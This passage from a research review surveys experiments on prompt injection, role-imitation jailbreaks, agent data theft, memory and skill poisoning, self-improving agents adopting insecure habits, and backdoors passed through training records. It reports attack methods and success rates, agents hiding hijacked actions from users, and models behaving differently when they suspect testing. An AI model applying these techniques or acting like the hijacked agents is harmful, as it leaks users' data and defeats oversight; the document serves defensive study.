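Ye and colleagues examined the models' internal activity with "role probes", because behaviour alone can't show whether a model mistakes the source of a text or recognises the source and complies anyway. A role probe is a simple classifier that takes h, the list of numbers a model computes internally for a token, and estimates P(role | h), the probability that the token belongs to a given role. To train the probes, they put identical passages of ordinary web text inside each of the five kinds of tag, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tags.

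They then applied a probe to a conversation about gardening:

- With the correct tags in place, the model's reasoning scored 85% on average as reasoning.
- With every tag removed, it scored 83%.
- With the whole conversation inside user tags, it scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text.

The probe had learned nothing about style, yet it responded to style as if it were a tag, which is the evidence that models encode style and tags as one signal. The researchers repeated the test on four models with 200 real conversations, labelling the users' words as tool output, as when an agent reads a planted command on a web page. The words still scored between 76% and 88% as user text.

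The scores also predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues sorted 626 attempts at harmful requests by how strongly the added text registered as reasoning. The success rate rose from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest. To test agents, they put the same command to steal a file into web pages, surrounded it with 212 different framings, and sampled 1,000 attempts. The success rate rose from 2% where the command registered least strongly as user text to 70% where it registered most strongly. Keeping the command fixed matters because a reworded one might succeed or fail depending on whether the model was trained on something similar.

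The framings could still have influenced the agent in some way that the probe doesn't measure, although higher probe scores predicted more success even among framings that named the same role. A more serious limit is that Ye and colleagues probed only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and left larger ones to future work.

### One failure or two

In a separate experiment, Ye and colleagues used the same kind of imitation to hijack an agent. They asked it to summarise a web page that contained a command to upload a file of secrets. The command alone succeeded 0% to 2% of the time on every model but one, where it succeeded 26% of the time. Adding imitation reasoning raised the rate to between 56% and 70% on all models. The same weakness can therefore enable both jailbreaks and disclosure of confidential data, and a model that resists nearly all familiar injections can still be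 vulnerable to a new one.

This doesn't make injection and jailbreaking the same failure. Ye and colleagues limit their claim to jailbreaks that imitate a trusted role and acknowledge that jailbreaking is broader. For example, a user who gets a model to comply through persistent argument may not have confused it about who is speaking. The hijacked agent also made two mistakes, since the planted command scored 51% as user text and the imitation reasoning scored 84% as the model's own.

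Other evidence favours treating prompt injection and jailbreaking as separate problems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, states that the model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every injection test reported. In tests of agents without the usual extra safeguards, however, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. These results would be unlikely if resisting injection and refusing malicious requests depended on a single ability. Chu also places jailbreaking in an agent's underlying model and injection in a different layer, its use of tools.

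The two views are compatible if confusion about sources is a shared cause of injections and some jailbreaks, and refusal can also fail for other reasons. This could be tested by making a model better at tracking where text came from, which should reduce both injections and imitation-based jailbreaks but leave other jailbreaks about as common. Training a model on known injections would mainly reduce the ones it had seen.

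### The Morris II worm

In March 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi described a laboratory attack that combined a prompt injection, a jailbreak and a data leak. In their paper, *Here Comes The AI Worm*, they named it Morris II, after a program that spread across the internet in 1988. They attacked an email assistant that stored incoming messages and retrieved relevant ones when it drafted replies. The attacker's message had no effect until the assistant retrieved it. The message then bypassed the model's restrictions, and the model wrote a reply containing personal data from other emails and a copy of the attacker's text. When the recipient's assistant stored that reply, the process could start again.

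The researchers also built a version that spread spam, and they tested the worm with Gemini Pro, GPT-4 and LLaVA, a model that accepts images. They worked in their own test environment and did not release the worm. The experiment showed that the steps could follow one another without anyone clicking on anything, but it gave little evidence of how far such a worm would travel between real assistants with different models and filters.

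Since then, data leaks and self-replication have mostly appeared separately. Cross notes that EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, allowed data theft with no action by the user, and the attack didn't need to replicate. Testers still look for self-replication, and Cross includes it among the October 2026 findings of OpenAI's red team, the staff who attack the company's own systems. A worm may also have less need for a jailbreak with today's agents, since sending mail is part of their ordinary work.

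### Test environments, judges and models that notice tests

Many of these rates apply only after an agent has read the attack. Anthropic chose browser environments in which the model always encounters the planted text, whereas a real agent may never open the page. *AgentCanary* (2026), which runs agents in working software environments, found that an instruction buried in ordinary task material was harder to notice but often less effective. A benchmark that presents the instruction by itself may therefore overstate how often agents obey and understate how hard the attack is to detect.

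Differences in results between tasks may also partly reflect which models and attacks were tested on each task. *INFUSE* (2026) reports 26,220 runs with 19 models, but some tasks have results from only 12 of them, and each attack can be used only in tasks that have a place to inject it.

The reported success rate also depends on how success is judged. *Divide and Inject* (2026) uses a language model to judge each attack from the record of the agent's actions. The agent must have acted on the planted instruction, not just read it, but the material it acted on only has to relate clearly to what the attacker wanted. A stricter standard would give a lower rate. The choice of standard affects jailbreaks more than data theft, because a program can check whether a file reached a server, while deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgement.

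Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge model linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice, up from 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The audits covered general behaviour rather than injection, but if suspicion makes a model more careful, injection tests will also understate how often it complies. The error could be larger for harmful requests than for harmless ones, since a web page that orders an agent to empty a bank account looks more like a test than one that asks for a summary in French.

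## Experiments on leaks of confidential data

Researchers who study data theft plant a secret that is harmless if leaked. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, gave an agent a fake access token and told it not to reveal the token to the user or send it anywhere except one trusted server. They then asked the agent to summarise a web page. The agent's tools only recorded the actions it attempted, so nothing left the researchers' computer. The attacker controlled only the text of the page.

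Each trial had two matched runs, one with a clean page and one with a page containing a planted instruction. A run counted as a leak if the agent tried to send the secret token to any other server or included it in its reply. An attack counted as successful only if the token leaked in the attacked run but not in the clean one, which excluded leaks that would have happened without the attack. The task did not require the token, so leaks were easy to identify. Leaks of many real secrets are harder to identify, because a password may belong in a message to one server but not to another.

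The token was already in the agent's context, and the agent took only one action per run. The experiment therefore tests whether a model will send a secret, but not whether it can find one.

### The same leak in open and routine wording

Rahman and Kim first tried ten familiar kinds of injection, most of which stated the request openly. GPT-4o did not leak the token in any of 200 trials. They then wrote pages that asked for the same leak but presented it as a routine technical step, or made the attacker's server look like the trusted one. GPT-4o leaked the token in 40% of these trials, including every trial on two of the pages. The table gives the results for all six models, from five families.

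| Model | Leaks, open requests | Leaks, reworded requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.0% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.0% | 27.5% |

The averages depend heavily on which pages the researchers wrote. Across five paraphrases of one of the two strongest pages, GPT-4o's leak rate ranged from 0% to 100%, with a mean of 52%. Thirteen new pages, each with a different pretext, produced no leaks in 130 trials. One of the pages that always extracted the secret from GPT-4o never did so with GPT-4o-mini. The experiment still shows that some wordings reliably extract a secret from a model with a perfect score on open requests, so a benchmark made only of such requests would have overrated GPT-4o.

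All six models are old, so the rates in the table are a poor guide to current agents. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the four open-weight models are small even for their time. Testing old models is common in the field. For example, *You Told Me to Do It* (2026), on leaks caused by instructions in software documentation, used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5.

These results are also a poor guide to how finished products behave. Rahman and Kim put some of their pages online and asked ChatGPT to summarise them, using their own account and a fake secret. ChatGPT leaked nothing in 48 valid trials, though the true leak rate could still be as high as about 7%. Rahman and Kim could not tell whether a filter, a stricter system prompt or a different underlying model explained the difference, and they checked only the reply for leaks.

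### Confusion or a broken refusal

The reworded pages may have worked by getting past a refusal, which would make the attack a kind of jailbreak, or because the model took the planted text for part of its task. To test this, Rahman and Kim deleted the confidentiality rule from GPT-4o's instructions. Without the rule, the open requests still produced no leaks, and the rate for the reworded ones rose only from 31.9% to 38.1%, a smaller difference than they had seen between two runs of an identical set-up. They conclude that the attack works because the model confuses instructions with data, and that it didn't have to overcome a refusal.

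The first half of this conclusion is better supported than the second. The written rule clearly did little, but GPT-4o ignored every open request even without it, so something else was stopping the model. A model that simply couldn't tell data from instructions should have followed some of the open requests too. GPT-4o may have learned to recognise attempts to obtain secrets during training, which deleting a rule from the prompt doesn't undo. In follow-up tests it never leaked the token when the page described it as a credential, which suggests that it had learned to react to certain words. A reworded page might succeed because it doesn't trigger that reaction, which would be a failure of refusal training as well as a confusion about sources.

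Mistral 7B's results fit the explanation that rewording works by avoiding a refusal. Of the six models, it complied most often with open requests and was the only one that rewording barely affected. Rahman and Kim acknowledge that their data are consistent with this explanation but treat Mistral as an anomaly, and one model is not much evidence either way.

The wording of the rule also affected the leak rate. When the researchers forbade GPT-4o to pass on the token in any form, it leaked in none of 120 trials. When they listed specific forbidden acts without the general clause, it leaked in 48.8%. So GPT-4o would apply a written rule to the page's request if the rule plainly covered it. It may have taken the original rule not to cover a step that looked like routine data handling. This third explanation involves neither a jailbreak nor a mistake about who was speaking.

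The ablation lacks a control in which the user makes the same request directly. If GPT-4o had sent the token at the user's request, the attacker would have had no refusal to overcome. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for newer models, using malicious tasks from AgentDojo, a widely used test environment for prompt injection. The planted text imitated a message from the user.

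| Model | Followed when the user asked | Followed when planted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |

Whether a request came from the user or from planted text made little difference for four of the six models. Opus 5 treated the two much the same, but still declined about 70% of the tasks. In a second test with harmless tasks, planted requests succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%. Opus 5 evidently failed to distinguish planted requests from the user's in both tests, and its refusals account for most of the gap between its results.

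This comes close to the four-condition experiment that would separate resistance to planted text from refusal of harmful requests. If the two worked independently, Opus 5 should follow about 0.95 × 28.6% ≈ 27% of the malicious planted requests, and it followed 29.7%. The estimate is rough because the harmless and malicious tasks came from different test environments. No model followed malicious requests noticeably more often when they came from planted text than when they came from its user, and Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 followed the planted ones considerably less often. The result may not hold for planted text that doesn't imitate the user. Edelman and colleagues also let the attacker insert any characters into a tool's output, which some real tools would filter.

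To leak data, an attacker needs the model to treat the planted text as an instruction, and the instruction must be one the model would follow if its user gave it. Ordinary office tasks usually meet the second condition, so the theft needs no jailbreak. Rahman and Kim's rewording could have helped with either condition, and their ablation can't separate the two.

### One tool for reading and sending

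*Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that does not require a separate tool for sending data. The agent could fetch web pages and search a company's internal documents, which included a secret about a project. A user asked it to summarise a blog post that contained an instruction invisible to human readers. When an agent requests a page, it sends the page's address to a server, and the address can contain data. The tool that brought in the attacker's text could therefore also send the secret out, even if the agent had no access to email. Web access thus met two of Willison's three conditions for data theft.

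Rall and colleagues counted an attack as successful only when their own server received the secret, which is a stricter test than counting attempts to send it. Other conditions made the attack easier. The agent went straight to the malicious page, whereas a real attacker would have to get the page into the agent's search results. The model's own training was also the only defence.

Rall and colleagues ran 1,068 attacks on each of 28 models, using 89 templates in 12 versions and trying each version once. Grok 4 leaked the secret 72.4% of the time, followed by Mercury at 29.1% and the largest Qwen3 model at 28.3%. Seventeen models leaked it less than 5% of the time, and six never did, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 nano. Size did not predict how often a model leaked the secret. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 leaked it more than three times as often as the 32-billion one, while Hermes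 4 leaked it 6.0% of the time with 70 billion parameters and 0.1% with 405 billion. Models from the same developer tended to leak at similar rates, which led the researchers to attribute the results to differences in safety training.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and their low scores need to be interpreted with some care. The altered versions of each template generally did worse than the original, partly because heavy alteration made the instruction hard for any model to follow. A low average over all 12 versions can therefore reflect a failure to understand the request rather than resistance to it. Fixed templates also miss weaknesses that they weren't written to find. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b leaked 1.0% of the time here, but it obeyed the plain planted command 26% of the time in the file-theft experiment by Ye and colleagues.

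### Leaks through a coordinating agent

Neither experiment restricted which data the agent could read. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) added access control to a system of several agents. A coordinating agent received the user's request and passed parts of it to two others, one that queried an employee database and one that sent email. The database had a public table and a private one containing social security numbers. The database agent could see the private table only when the current user had permission, so an attacker without permission could not get the private data by jailbreaking the system or typing instructions into it.

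The attacker could, however, get text into the public table, for example as a junior employee or through a customer complaint that the company's software filed automatically. The text stayed there until someone with permission asked an ordinary question that led the database agent to read it. If the attack worked, the database agent retrieved the private numbers and got the coordinator to have them emailed to the attacker. The attack never broke the access check, because the database agent acted as a confused deputy, using legitimate access on the attacker's behalf. An instruction in an assistant's memory can similarly stay inactive until a later request triggers it.

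Naik and colleagues ran 3,000 trials on each of five models and counted a success only if the right data reached the right address. They report E, the expected number of queries per leak:

E = ⌈total runs ÷ runs that leaked⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. Each value of E for a given database size comes from 500 runs, so an E of 500 means a single leak. They also tested a version without the email agent, in which the planted text was an instruction to copy the private data into the public table, where the attacker could read it. The table below gives the range across three database sizes for attackers who knew the database's layout.

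| Model | Queries per leak, by email | Queries per leak, by public table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4–6 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 8–10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 3–4 |
| o4-mini | 500, or no leak | 16–100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leak | 9–12 |

Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack that used email, and often flagged the planted text as suspicious. When nearly identical text used a different channel, it leaked data in about one in ten queries. Naik and colleagues guess that training had taught it to recognise phishing, with an unfamiliar email address as the warning sign. Their guess matches the pattern in GPT-4o, which protected a token when the page called it a credential. Both models seem to have reacted to a familiar feature of attacks, and their protection depended on that feature being present.

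Attackers who didn't know the layout did worse, and the public table had a less consistent advantage over email. Sonnet 4 and o4-mini still leaked only through the table, though rarely, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked at least as often by email.

Combining a strong model with a weak one protected data better when the strong model read the database than when it coordinated. When Sonnet 4 coordinated and GPT-4.1 mini read the database, the system leaked once every 6 to 16 queries. With the roles reversed, four of six configurations never leaked, and the other two took 84 and 250 queries to leak. In the first setup, GPT-4.1 mini paraphrased the planted instruction before passing it on, so Sonnet 4 never received the original text, which it might have flagged as suspicious. A strong coordinator is therefore a weak safeguard if another agent has already restated the attacker's instruction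 as part of its own report.

All five models date from 2025. Naik and colleagues argue that even rare leaks matter because a company of 100 people could lose its data within five days at a rate of one leak per 500 queries. The calculation assumes that each person makes one query a day, has access to the private table and reads the planted text each time. The experiment was designed to meet the last two conditions, but they would be unusual in an office. Even if all three assumptions hold, the chance of at least one leak in 500 independent queries is 1 − (499/500)⁵⁰⁰, or about 63%.

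### Where a hijacked agent leaves its task

Success rates show how often leaks happen but not the steps that led to them. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) provides 12,536 sequences of agent actions, with a label for each of the 71,024 steps. The labels mark where the agent read an injection, which later steps served the attacker, and where the agent resisted. In one sequence, a banking agent checks a customer's credit score and balance, reads a false policy notice while looking up fees, and then adds the attacker as a payee.

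The 5,536 successful attacks follow three patterns. In 3,136 of them, every step after the injection serves the attacker. In 1,500, the agent follows the injection for one or two steps, detects a problem and returns to the user's task. In the remaining 900, it continues the user's task after reading the injection, later takes one action for the attacker, and then resumes the task. The injection nearly always appears at the second or third step, and on average 2.23 steps serve the attacker. It typically enters through a tool that reads something, such as an email or a web page, and causes harm through a tool that sends or changes something.

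Llama 3.3 70B wrote all the sequences, so none of them record the behavior of real agents. The instructions it was given fixed the three patterns and roughly where the injection should go. The step numbers therefore reflect the design of the collection, and the proportions don't show how often each pattern occurs in practice. It is more plausible that agents generally move from reading to sending, since an agent has to read the attacker's text before it can act on it.

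The collection is more useful for showing which departures from the agent's task are hard to detect. Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained a simple classifier on surface features, such as messages to unfamiliar recipients and suspicious keywords. It caught 88.0% of the attacks in which the agent never returned to its task, but only 23.1% of those in which the agent took a single delayed action and 8.2% of those in which the agent recovered.

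Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, found a related pattern when they ran agents in AgentDojo and examined 2,087 successful hijacks. The agent had stopped right after the attacker's action in 70.92% of the cases where its final reply revealed that action, and had returned to the user's task before replying in 67.70% of the cases where the reply concealed it. An agent tends to report the last thing it did, so a user may never hear about a leak that happened partway through.

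### Leaks that need no planted text

An agent can also disclose data when nobody is attacking it. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 agents 936 office tasks that they could complete without revealing any protected information. In one, a recruiter asked for an update on a candidate, and the agent included a confidential background check in its message to the hiring manager. The share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The researchers worded the tasks to tempt agents into sharing too much, so rates in everyday work are probably lower. Still, these agents leaked data far more often than those in most of the theft experiments, which used much older models.

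The agents were better at protecting data that looked secret. On average they leaked credit card numbers 17.1% of the time and social security numbers 29.4% of the time, against 84.7% for personal preferences. Experiments that plant a token or a social security number may understate how easily agents leak information that looks less secret. Comparing against a matched clean run would also exclude leaks like the recruiter's, because the agent would have made them without an injection. Excluding them is right for measuring what an injection adds, but they still expose people's data.

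Confidential data sometimes leaks through the model's own replies. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a direct attack on secrets kept in a system prompt, in which an automated attacker could make ten attempts per round and read every reply. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro disclosed every secret within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lasted longer, but within 300 rounds it disclosed all three secrets in a single reply. Restricting an agent's tools can't prevent this kind of leak, because the attacker receives the replies directly. Keeping secrets out of the context is a surer remedy.

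A low leak rate does not show whether an agent also refuses legitimate tasks. *CredLeakBench* (2026) tests whether agents enter passwords on phishing sites, and it reports both leaks and refusals to log in to genuine sites.

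## Experiments on injections stored in an agent's memory or skills

An injected instruction can remain after the session ends if it is stored in a document store, a saved memory or a skill. A document store holds files, emails and web pages, which the software searches for passages relevant to the current request. A saved memory holds notes about the user, such as preferences and current projects. A skill is a written procedure for a recurring task, often a single text file. People write many skills, but in some systems a language model writes and revises them from records of the agent's past work.

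Memories can persist in either of the two ways that Brodt and colleagues describe. Some assistants load all their notes in every session, while others search their notes as they would search documents. Skills resemble searched text in that an agent usually loads one only when a task calls for it. But skills are already instructions for the agent, so an attacker doesn't have to make text planted in one pass for a command, as they would in a document.

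Injected text succeeds more often when it stays in the context longer, even within a single session. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found in *AGENTSYS* that attacks in four-step tasks succeeded 60.53% of the time when the agent read them at the first step and 15.38% when it read them at the second.

### Saving, retrieving and using a false memory

An attack through memory works only if the system saves the planted text, retrieves it in a later session and lets it affect what the model does. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured these steps separately. Their attacker controlled a document that the user gave to an assistant, and tried to make the assistant save an invented fact about the user.

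Models differed widely in how many false memories they saved. GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8% and Kimi-K2.6 up to 95%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 that concerned an agent's actions. Once a later session had retrieved a false memory, agents did what the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of tests, depending on the model. The researchers tested this step on every model, including those that rarely save such memories, so a high rate at this step doesn't mean that the whole attack would often work.

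They also combined the three steps for assistants that use a separate program to manage memory. The attacker's aim appeared in 41.0% to 73.9% of the conversation tests and in at most 66% of the agent tasks closely related to the planted goal.

### A theft delayed by 100 sessions

Trojan Hippo is an attack that plants an instruction in one session and steals data in another. Security researchers had already demonstrated such thefts through ChatGPT's memory. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) compared the attack across four types of memory.

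The researchers built a simulated email assistant. The attacker sent it one email, which the assistant read while working for its user. The assistant then completed up to 100 ordinary sessions before the user mentioned something sensitive about money, health, tax, a legal matter or their identity. A theft counted only if the assistant emailed the attacker all the personal details in the user's message. An automated attacker refined the emails on practice cases, and the researchers then tested the best ones on new cases, with 60 runs for each figure. The table shows how often the theft succeeded after 100 sessions. For GPT-5, the researchers reused the emails written for GPT-5-mini without adapting them.

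| Type of memory | When the text returns | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of notes | Every time | 85% | 15% | 5% |
| Running history of conversations | Every time, until it no longer fits | 100% | 60% | 35% |
| Searched history of conversations | When a query matches | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| Searched facts, extracted by a model | When a query matches | 80% | 85% | 0% |

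Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the success rate was high immediately after the attack and did not steadily decline over 100 sessions. The order of the harmless sessions mattered more than the number that had passed. When the researchers shuffled these sessions 20 times for the running history, the theft succeeded every time in 14 of the orders and much less often in the other six.

Loading the stored text into every session did not reliably make theft more likely. GPT-5-mini was safest with the list of notes, even though the whole list entered every session. A likely reason is that the model has to choose to add a note to the list, so it may never save the attacker's instruction, while the other three memory types save conversations automatically.

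Memory also lets an attacker meet Willison's three conditions for data theft at different times. The untrusted text arrives in one session and the user supplies the private data in a message in another, so the assistant needs no access to private records. Meta's Rule of Two applies to a single session, so it would miss this attack unless developers treated the memory as untrusted input.

One of the defences that Das and colleagues tested labels everything the assistant saves after reading the inbox, and blocks outgoing mail in any session that loads labelled text. No theft succeeded against it, and the researchers proved that none can as long as the labels follow the text everywhere, but the assistant can no longer reply to an email it has just read. Another defence, saving nothing after the assistant reads the inbox, reduced the success rate of thefts to between 0% and 5%, but the assistant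 then forgot useful facts from the emails. Cutting each saved note to 80 characters made no difference for Gemini 3.1 Pro with the list of notes, where thefts still succeeded 85% of the time.

These rates are closer to a worst case than to everyday risk. The attacker knew the assistant's system prompt, tools and type of memory, and the assistant could send mail without anyone's approval. The models tested are also older than the best ones of late 2026.

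### Skills written from planted experience

A self-evolving skill system records an agent's work, and a language model called the evolver writes useful lessons from those records into a skill that the agent uses on later tasks. Three studies published between August and November 2026 tested whether an outsider who could not edit a skill could still plant a harmful behaviour in it.

In *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a system revise a spreadsheet skill using 30 records, 3 of which the attacker supplied. They used harmless stand-ins for the planted behaviours, which were leaking credentials, deleting source files, installing software from the attacker's source and switching off safety checks. The researchers examined the text of the finished skill, and no agent carried out the behaviours.

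The other two studies planted backdoors and then ran agents with the resulting skills. In *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (Luo, Wang and Shu, 2026), the attacker could only submit queries, like an ordinary user. The agent's work on those queries produced the bad records, which made up 20 of the 40 records in each main test. In *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker could add up to 20 tasks, with reference answers, to the set the agent learned from.

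| Study | Skill system | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | SkillClaw | The skill's text contains the behaviour | 91.0% (546 of 600) |
| Chen and colleagues | Trace2Skill | The skill's text contains the behaviour | 61.5% (369 of 600) |
| Luo and colleagues | SkillOpt | The agent shows the behaviour and completes the triggered task | 45.6–70.6%, depending on the model |
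| Luo and colleagues | Trace2Skill | The agent shows the behaviour and completes the triggered task | 46.7–70.6%, depending on the model |
| Lin and colleagues | Four systems | The agent shows the behaviour on a triggered task | 79.6% on average |

The attack with the highest figure in the table isn't the most dangerous one, because the studies measured different things. Lin and colleagues divide such an attack into four stages: the rule enters a skill, the agent loads that skill, the agent follows the rule, and following it has the intended effect. Chen and colleagues measured only the first stage. A later stage can fail even when the earlier ones succeed. In one test by Lin and colleagues, changing the planted tasks raised the rate at which the rule entered a skill from 40% to 80%, but the agent never loaded the skill that contained it.

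A few consistent records were enough to get a behaviour into a skill. In a smaller test by Chen and colleagues, one bad record among 30 succeeded in 5 of 25 trials, two succeeded in 21, and three succeeded in all 25. Three bad records among 100 still succeeded in 22 of 25. An evolver is meant to ignore one-off events and keep what recurs, so an attacker who contributes the same lesson several times resembles a reliable source. Chen and colleagues also tried accepting a lesson only if at least three separate users supported it. This check blocked all 25 poisoned updates when the bad records came from a single source, though an attacker with several accounts might get past it.

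How a system learns also affects which behaviours end up in its skills. The advice to switch off safety checks entered SkillClaw's skills in 97.3% of trials but Trace2Skill's in only 18.7%. In this experiment Trace2Skill was learning from failed tasks, and disabling a safety check rarely looks like a way to fix a failed spreadsheet task.

None of the three studies reports how often the planted behaviour appeared on tasks without the trigger (clean tasks). Luo and colleagues and Lin and colleagues instead report accuracy on clean tasks. In the main tests by Lin and colleagues, accuracy fell by an average of 1.1 percentage points. Accuracy is weak evidence that the backdoor stayed inactive on clean tasks, because the planted behaviour was usually an extra action that left the answer correct. An agent could have performed it on every clean task without losing accuracy.

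Lin and colleagues provide better evidence from a second kind of attack, designed to make the agent answer wrongly when a trigger is present. With the poisoned skill, an agent running on Kimi-K2.5 answered 86.2% of questions about tables correctly without the trigger and 19.6% with it. With an unpoisoned skill, it answered 86.0% correctly, so in this case the backdoor had no visible effect on clean tasks.

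Further learning didn't remove the backdoors. After poisoning a skill, Luo and colleagues updated it up to five times using harmless records. The attack's success rate stayed between 42.2% and 46.7%, with no downward trend.

### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a machine can run) that secretly inserted a backdoor into other programs. It also copied this behavior into any new compiler it built, so recompiling from clean source code didn't remove it. Roesner and Kohno (2026) asked in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* whether something similar could happen to coding agents that improve themselves. These agents attempt a benchmark, a set of programming tasks with tests, and then revise their own instructions or tools, but not the underlying model, to score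 better.

The attacker controlled only the benchmark, which favoured the insecure habit of switching off the check that a website's security certificate is genuine. A program without this check may send data to an impostor. Roesner and Kohno then ran each evolved agent three times on each of 10 ordinary tasks with valid certificates. The attack used no trigger because the habit was meant to appear on clean tasks.

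The attack worked on two of the three systems as published. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and Hyperagents wrote insecure code in all 30 attempts after every poisoned run, and in none after training on a clean version of the benchmark. The third system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, has a built-in instruction to look for general improvements rather than fixes for particular tasks. It became vulnerable only after the researchers changed that instruction, which a real attacker couldn't do. Even then, it wrote insecure code in all 30 attempts with Qwen3.5-397B but in none with Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Sonnet 4.5 was also the model used in the poisoned Hyperagents runs.

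Roesner and Kohno next took one contaminated agent from each system and let it keep improving itself on other benchmarks. The table shows how many of 30 attempts at ordinary tasks were still insecure afterwards.

| Benchmark used afterwards | Darwin Gödel Machine (modified) | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The poisoned one again | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| Its clean counterpart | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| A general security benchmark | 27 | 30 | 30 |
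| One designed to penalise this habit | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The clean counterpart had almost no effect because insecure code passes its tests too. The security benchmark included a task on certificates, but the task didn't mention secure connections, and the agent often solved it without using the contaminated instruction or tool. Only the benchmark designed with knowledge of the poison made a large difference. Hyperagents deleted the bad instruction. SICA kept it in a weaker form, for use when a task explicitly calls for it, and the Darwin Gödel Machine added a safe tool but kept the unsafe one. The experiment tested only one agent per system, so it shows that contamination can survive further improvement but not how often it would.

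### Reading and deleting stored text

Deleting the harmful text repairs a skill or a memory, but a model's parameters (weights) contain no such text to delete. The repair works only if someone finds every copy of the text and recognises it as harmful.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, followed a single poisoned tool result through five memory systems and found all of them vulnerable. They distinguish between persistence, where the original entry comes back, and propagation, where later sessions write the planted instruction into further entries. For example, an agent that acts on a false preference for forwarding invoices may save a record of having forwarded one. Deleting the original entry leaves that record in place, and a search for the attacker's wording may not find it because some memory systems reword or merge what they save.

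Das and colleagues point out that users can read memories kept as a list of notes, but that memories stored for searching leave no trace a user can inspect.

Skills create a further problem because the evolver, not the attacker, writes the harmful text. Once it has turned bad records into a rule, deleting the records doesn't change the skill, just as deleting training data doesn't change a model already trained on it. Chen and colleagues point out that checking where the skill came from doesn't help either, because the trusted system wrote it.

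Reviewers may also read the harmful text and approve it. Three language-model reviewers check every change SICA proposes to itself. In the runs with Qwen3.5-397B, all three endorsed switching off certificate checks everywhere because it raised the score. When Roesner and Kohno added a security reviewer, it approved the first such change and blocked the next. A person reading the same instruction would probably have objected, but these systems are built to run without a person involved.

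A poisoned skill might eventually reinforce itself, because agents that use it produce new records of the same behaviour, which the evolver could treat as independent confirmation. Chen and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't measure it, because they stopped after one round of learning. They also note that some systems already update the model's parameters as well as its skills. If sessions shaped by a poisoned skill became training examples, the behaviour could pass into the weights, and deleting the skill would no longer remove it.

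## Experiments on injections that enter training data

Developers often train a small, cheap agent on records of a larger agent at work. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the larger agent (the teacher) obeys a planted instruction while producing those records, and the smaller agent (the student) then learns from them. An attacker who controls a web page or a tool's output could change a model's parameters this way without access to the training data. The supplier's email would have to follow a similar route to poison a later model.

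### A teacher that obeys planted text

Boisvert and colleagues describe an agent as a policy π, a rule that turns an observation o, such as a web page or a tool result, into probabilities for the agent's next action. If θ′ stands for the student's parameters after fine-tuning and t for the trigger, a backdoor is a policy with two modes:

π_θ′(o) = π†_θ′(o) if o contains t, and π*_θ′(o) otherwise

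The dagger marks the attacker's mode and the star marks the normal mode. The attacker wants the agent to be very likely to take the harmful action in the attacker's mode, but to do its job properly in the normal mode so that tests on ordinary tasks don't reveal the harmful behavior.

Each record is a sequence of observations and actions. At one step of a poisoned record, the teacher receives o† = (o, t, j), where o is the ordinary content, t the trigger and j the injected instruction. The poisoning works only if the teacher follows j and responds with the harmful action a†. Fine-tuning then trains the student to respond to o† with a†.

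The researchers used two test environments. In τ-Bench, an agent serves the customers of an online shop. The attacker controlled one tool's output and used it to instruct the agent to send the customer's personal details to an outside server. In WebArena, an agent carries out tasks on websites. The attacker controlled hidden text on some of the pages and used it to instruct the agent to send out the goal its user had given it.

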